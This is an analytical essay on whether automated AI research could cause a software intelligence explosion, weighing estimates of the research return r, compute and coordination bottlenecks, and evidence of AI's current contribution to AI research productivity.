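Forecasts that AI will accelerate its own progress depend on how much efficiency improves as researchers do more work. The usual measure is the return to software research, r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. In their toy model, a fixed number of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need 4.5 months to write 18, so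 progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need 1.5 months to write the next three, and each later doubling is faster still, so efficiency grows without limit as the total time approaches eight months.

In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, while the number of AI researchers doubles. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

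2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days at an r of 3, and 41, 55, 74 and 100 days at an r of 0.7. Even in the slower case, AI software would become about 30 times better in just under a year, so an r below 1 does not rule out a period of very fast progress.

Eth and Davidson base their estimate of r on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which gave a central value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For language models, they raise the range to about 1 to 4, because training efficiency leaves out some improvements in capability and because different kinds of software gains multiply. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had increasing amounts of hardware when they made the past gains. Their argument makes acceleration plausible, but the final range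 includes values on both sides of the threshold and depends on adjustments they made by judgement rather than measurement.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one. These estimates include only progress from better software, so any growth in compute would add to it.

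### What a faster rate does to r

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r has a simple formula:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues use threefold yearly growth for both efficiency and research effort, which gives an r of exactly 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still grows threefold, r rises to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, describes this increase in r as severalfold, but the formula gives only a little more than twofold. His interval for efficiency growth, 2 to 50 times a year, corresponds to an r between 0.6 and 3.6, so progress could either slow or accelerate.

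Changing only the efficiency rate may be wrong. The threefold figure comes mostly from years before reasoning models, while the tenfold figure includes recent post-training, and research effort may also have grown faster in this later period. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew fivefold a year rather than threefold, a tenfold efficiency gain would imply an r of 1.4 instead of 2.1.

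Accounting for scale-dependent gains lowers the estimate of r further. The formula counts every efficiency improvement as a result of research, including those that came from using an old idea on a larger training run. In the earlier example, fivefold growth in compute raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.87 a year without any new ideas. Removing this effect lowers r by 0.57, from 1 to 0.43 at a measured rate of 3×, and from 2.1 to 1.5 at 10×. A forecaster who updates the efficiency rate but ignores scale dependence will therefore overestimate the chance of acceleration.

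### The compute bottleneck

Ho uses this argument against a rapid acceleration. Automated researchers may invent good algorithms quickly, but if the benefits appear only in larger training runs, a fixed supply of chips will limit progress. In his article for Epoch AI, Ho says the evidence made him think an explosion less likely, although he doesn't consider the bottleneck strong enough to rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

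AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A million automated researchers would have to share that compute. Small experiments use less compute, but they can mislead. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many improvements look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Studies of optimisers have also found gains that shrink at larger scale.

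Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around these limits. A more efficient recipe also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers could also stop failing experiments sooner, catch errors before a run begins, and predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was predicting how one recipe would scale, and it is harder to predict which of two recipes will be better at a scale where nobody has tried either.

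Long training runs could also cause delays, since each generation of AI systems that do research has to finish training before it can help build the next. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, a developer could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still train with ten times the effective compute. They argue that the delay would slow an acceleration but probably not prevent it.

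Data may offer a way round the training-compute bottleneck. Ho suggests that AI researchers might improve models by building better reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks and automatic checks used to train models. Their value may depend less on the size of the pretraining run. But Redwood Research warns against treating all data as an algorithmic gain. If a company pays many people to build environments by hand, its progress depends on money and labour and will not speed up just because its research ideas improve.

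More chips or data would not remove every limit on progress. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that progress may depend on how well people can divide research among millions of AI workers, coordinate it and combine the results. Doubling the number of researchers does not double progress if half of them repeat or wait for the others' work.

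Existing data can't settle how easily cheap AI labour could replace scarce experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes targeted experiments. A company could give some research teams more staff, others more compute and others both, then compare how much each team improved a training recipe.

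### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI would have to be to its own developers before progress could accelerate with no growth in human staff or compute. The condition is

r × (increase in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of ln efficiency) > 1

With an r of 1 and a slope of 6.5, each extra point on the ECI must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this rule, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

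The evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

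That conclusion depends on the efficiency rate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the same 9% is enough to sustain an acceleration. But the slope of 6.5 is probably too high. With a slope of 4, the threshold would be 25% for a threefold yearly gain and 12% for a tenfold one, so 9% would fall short in both cases. AI may also be less useful than the 9% implies. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4% per point, below all of these thresholds.

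A direct test suggests that current AI agents quickly run out of useful ideas. METR researchers had agents try to speed up NanoGPT training and compared their cost with that of human contributors, whose labour they valued at about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply but plateaued after spending a few thousand dollars per run. NanoGPT training had already been heavily optimised and the goal was narrow, so agents might do better on a company's own unexplored ideas. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that ten times as much AI labour will produce ten times as much progress.

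AI's contribution is growing. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. Neither figure measures the effect on efficiency, but both support Cunningham and colleagues' view that the effect of each index point on research productivity is rising. A threshold that AI has not yet reached could therefore still be within a few years' progress.

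### AI's part in OpenAI's pretraining

Jakub Pachocki's essay for OpenAI is one of the few public accounts of AI's role in a frontier company's pretraining research. He credits AI with "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models, but attributes only a smaller part of the fall in loss in 2026 to automation. At most part of that fall is therefore evidence that AI was already accelerating its own development.

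Pachocki thinks this could change quickly. He can imagine an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as early as 2027, similar to the recent run of mathematical results from OpenAI's models. He argues that researchers in deep learning, like those in mathematics, have a history of missing simple ideas for years. But he acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A computer can often check a finished proof with little computation, whereas a new pretraining recipe may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works.

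If the missed ideas improve small and large models equally, AI could test them on small models with little compute, and the compute bottleneck would matter less. If they help only at large scale, the avalanche would be delayed until more chips were available. OpenAI has not said how much its AI-designed changes improved efficiency or how much compute it took to test them, so a forecaster cannot yet use Pachocki's statement to estimate r.
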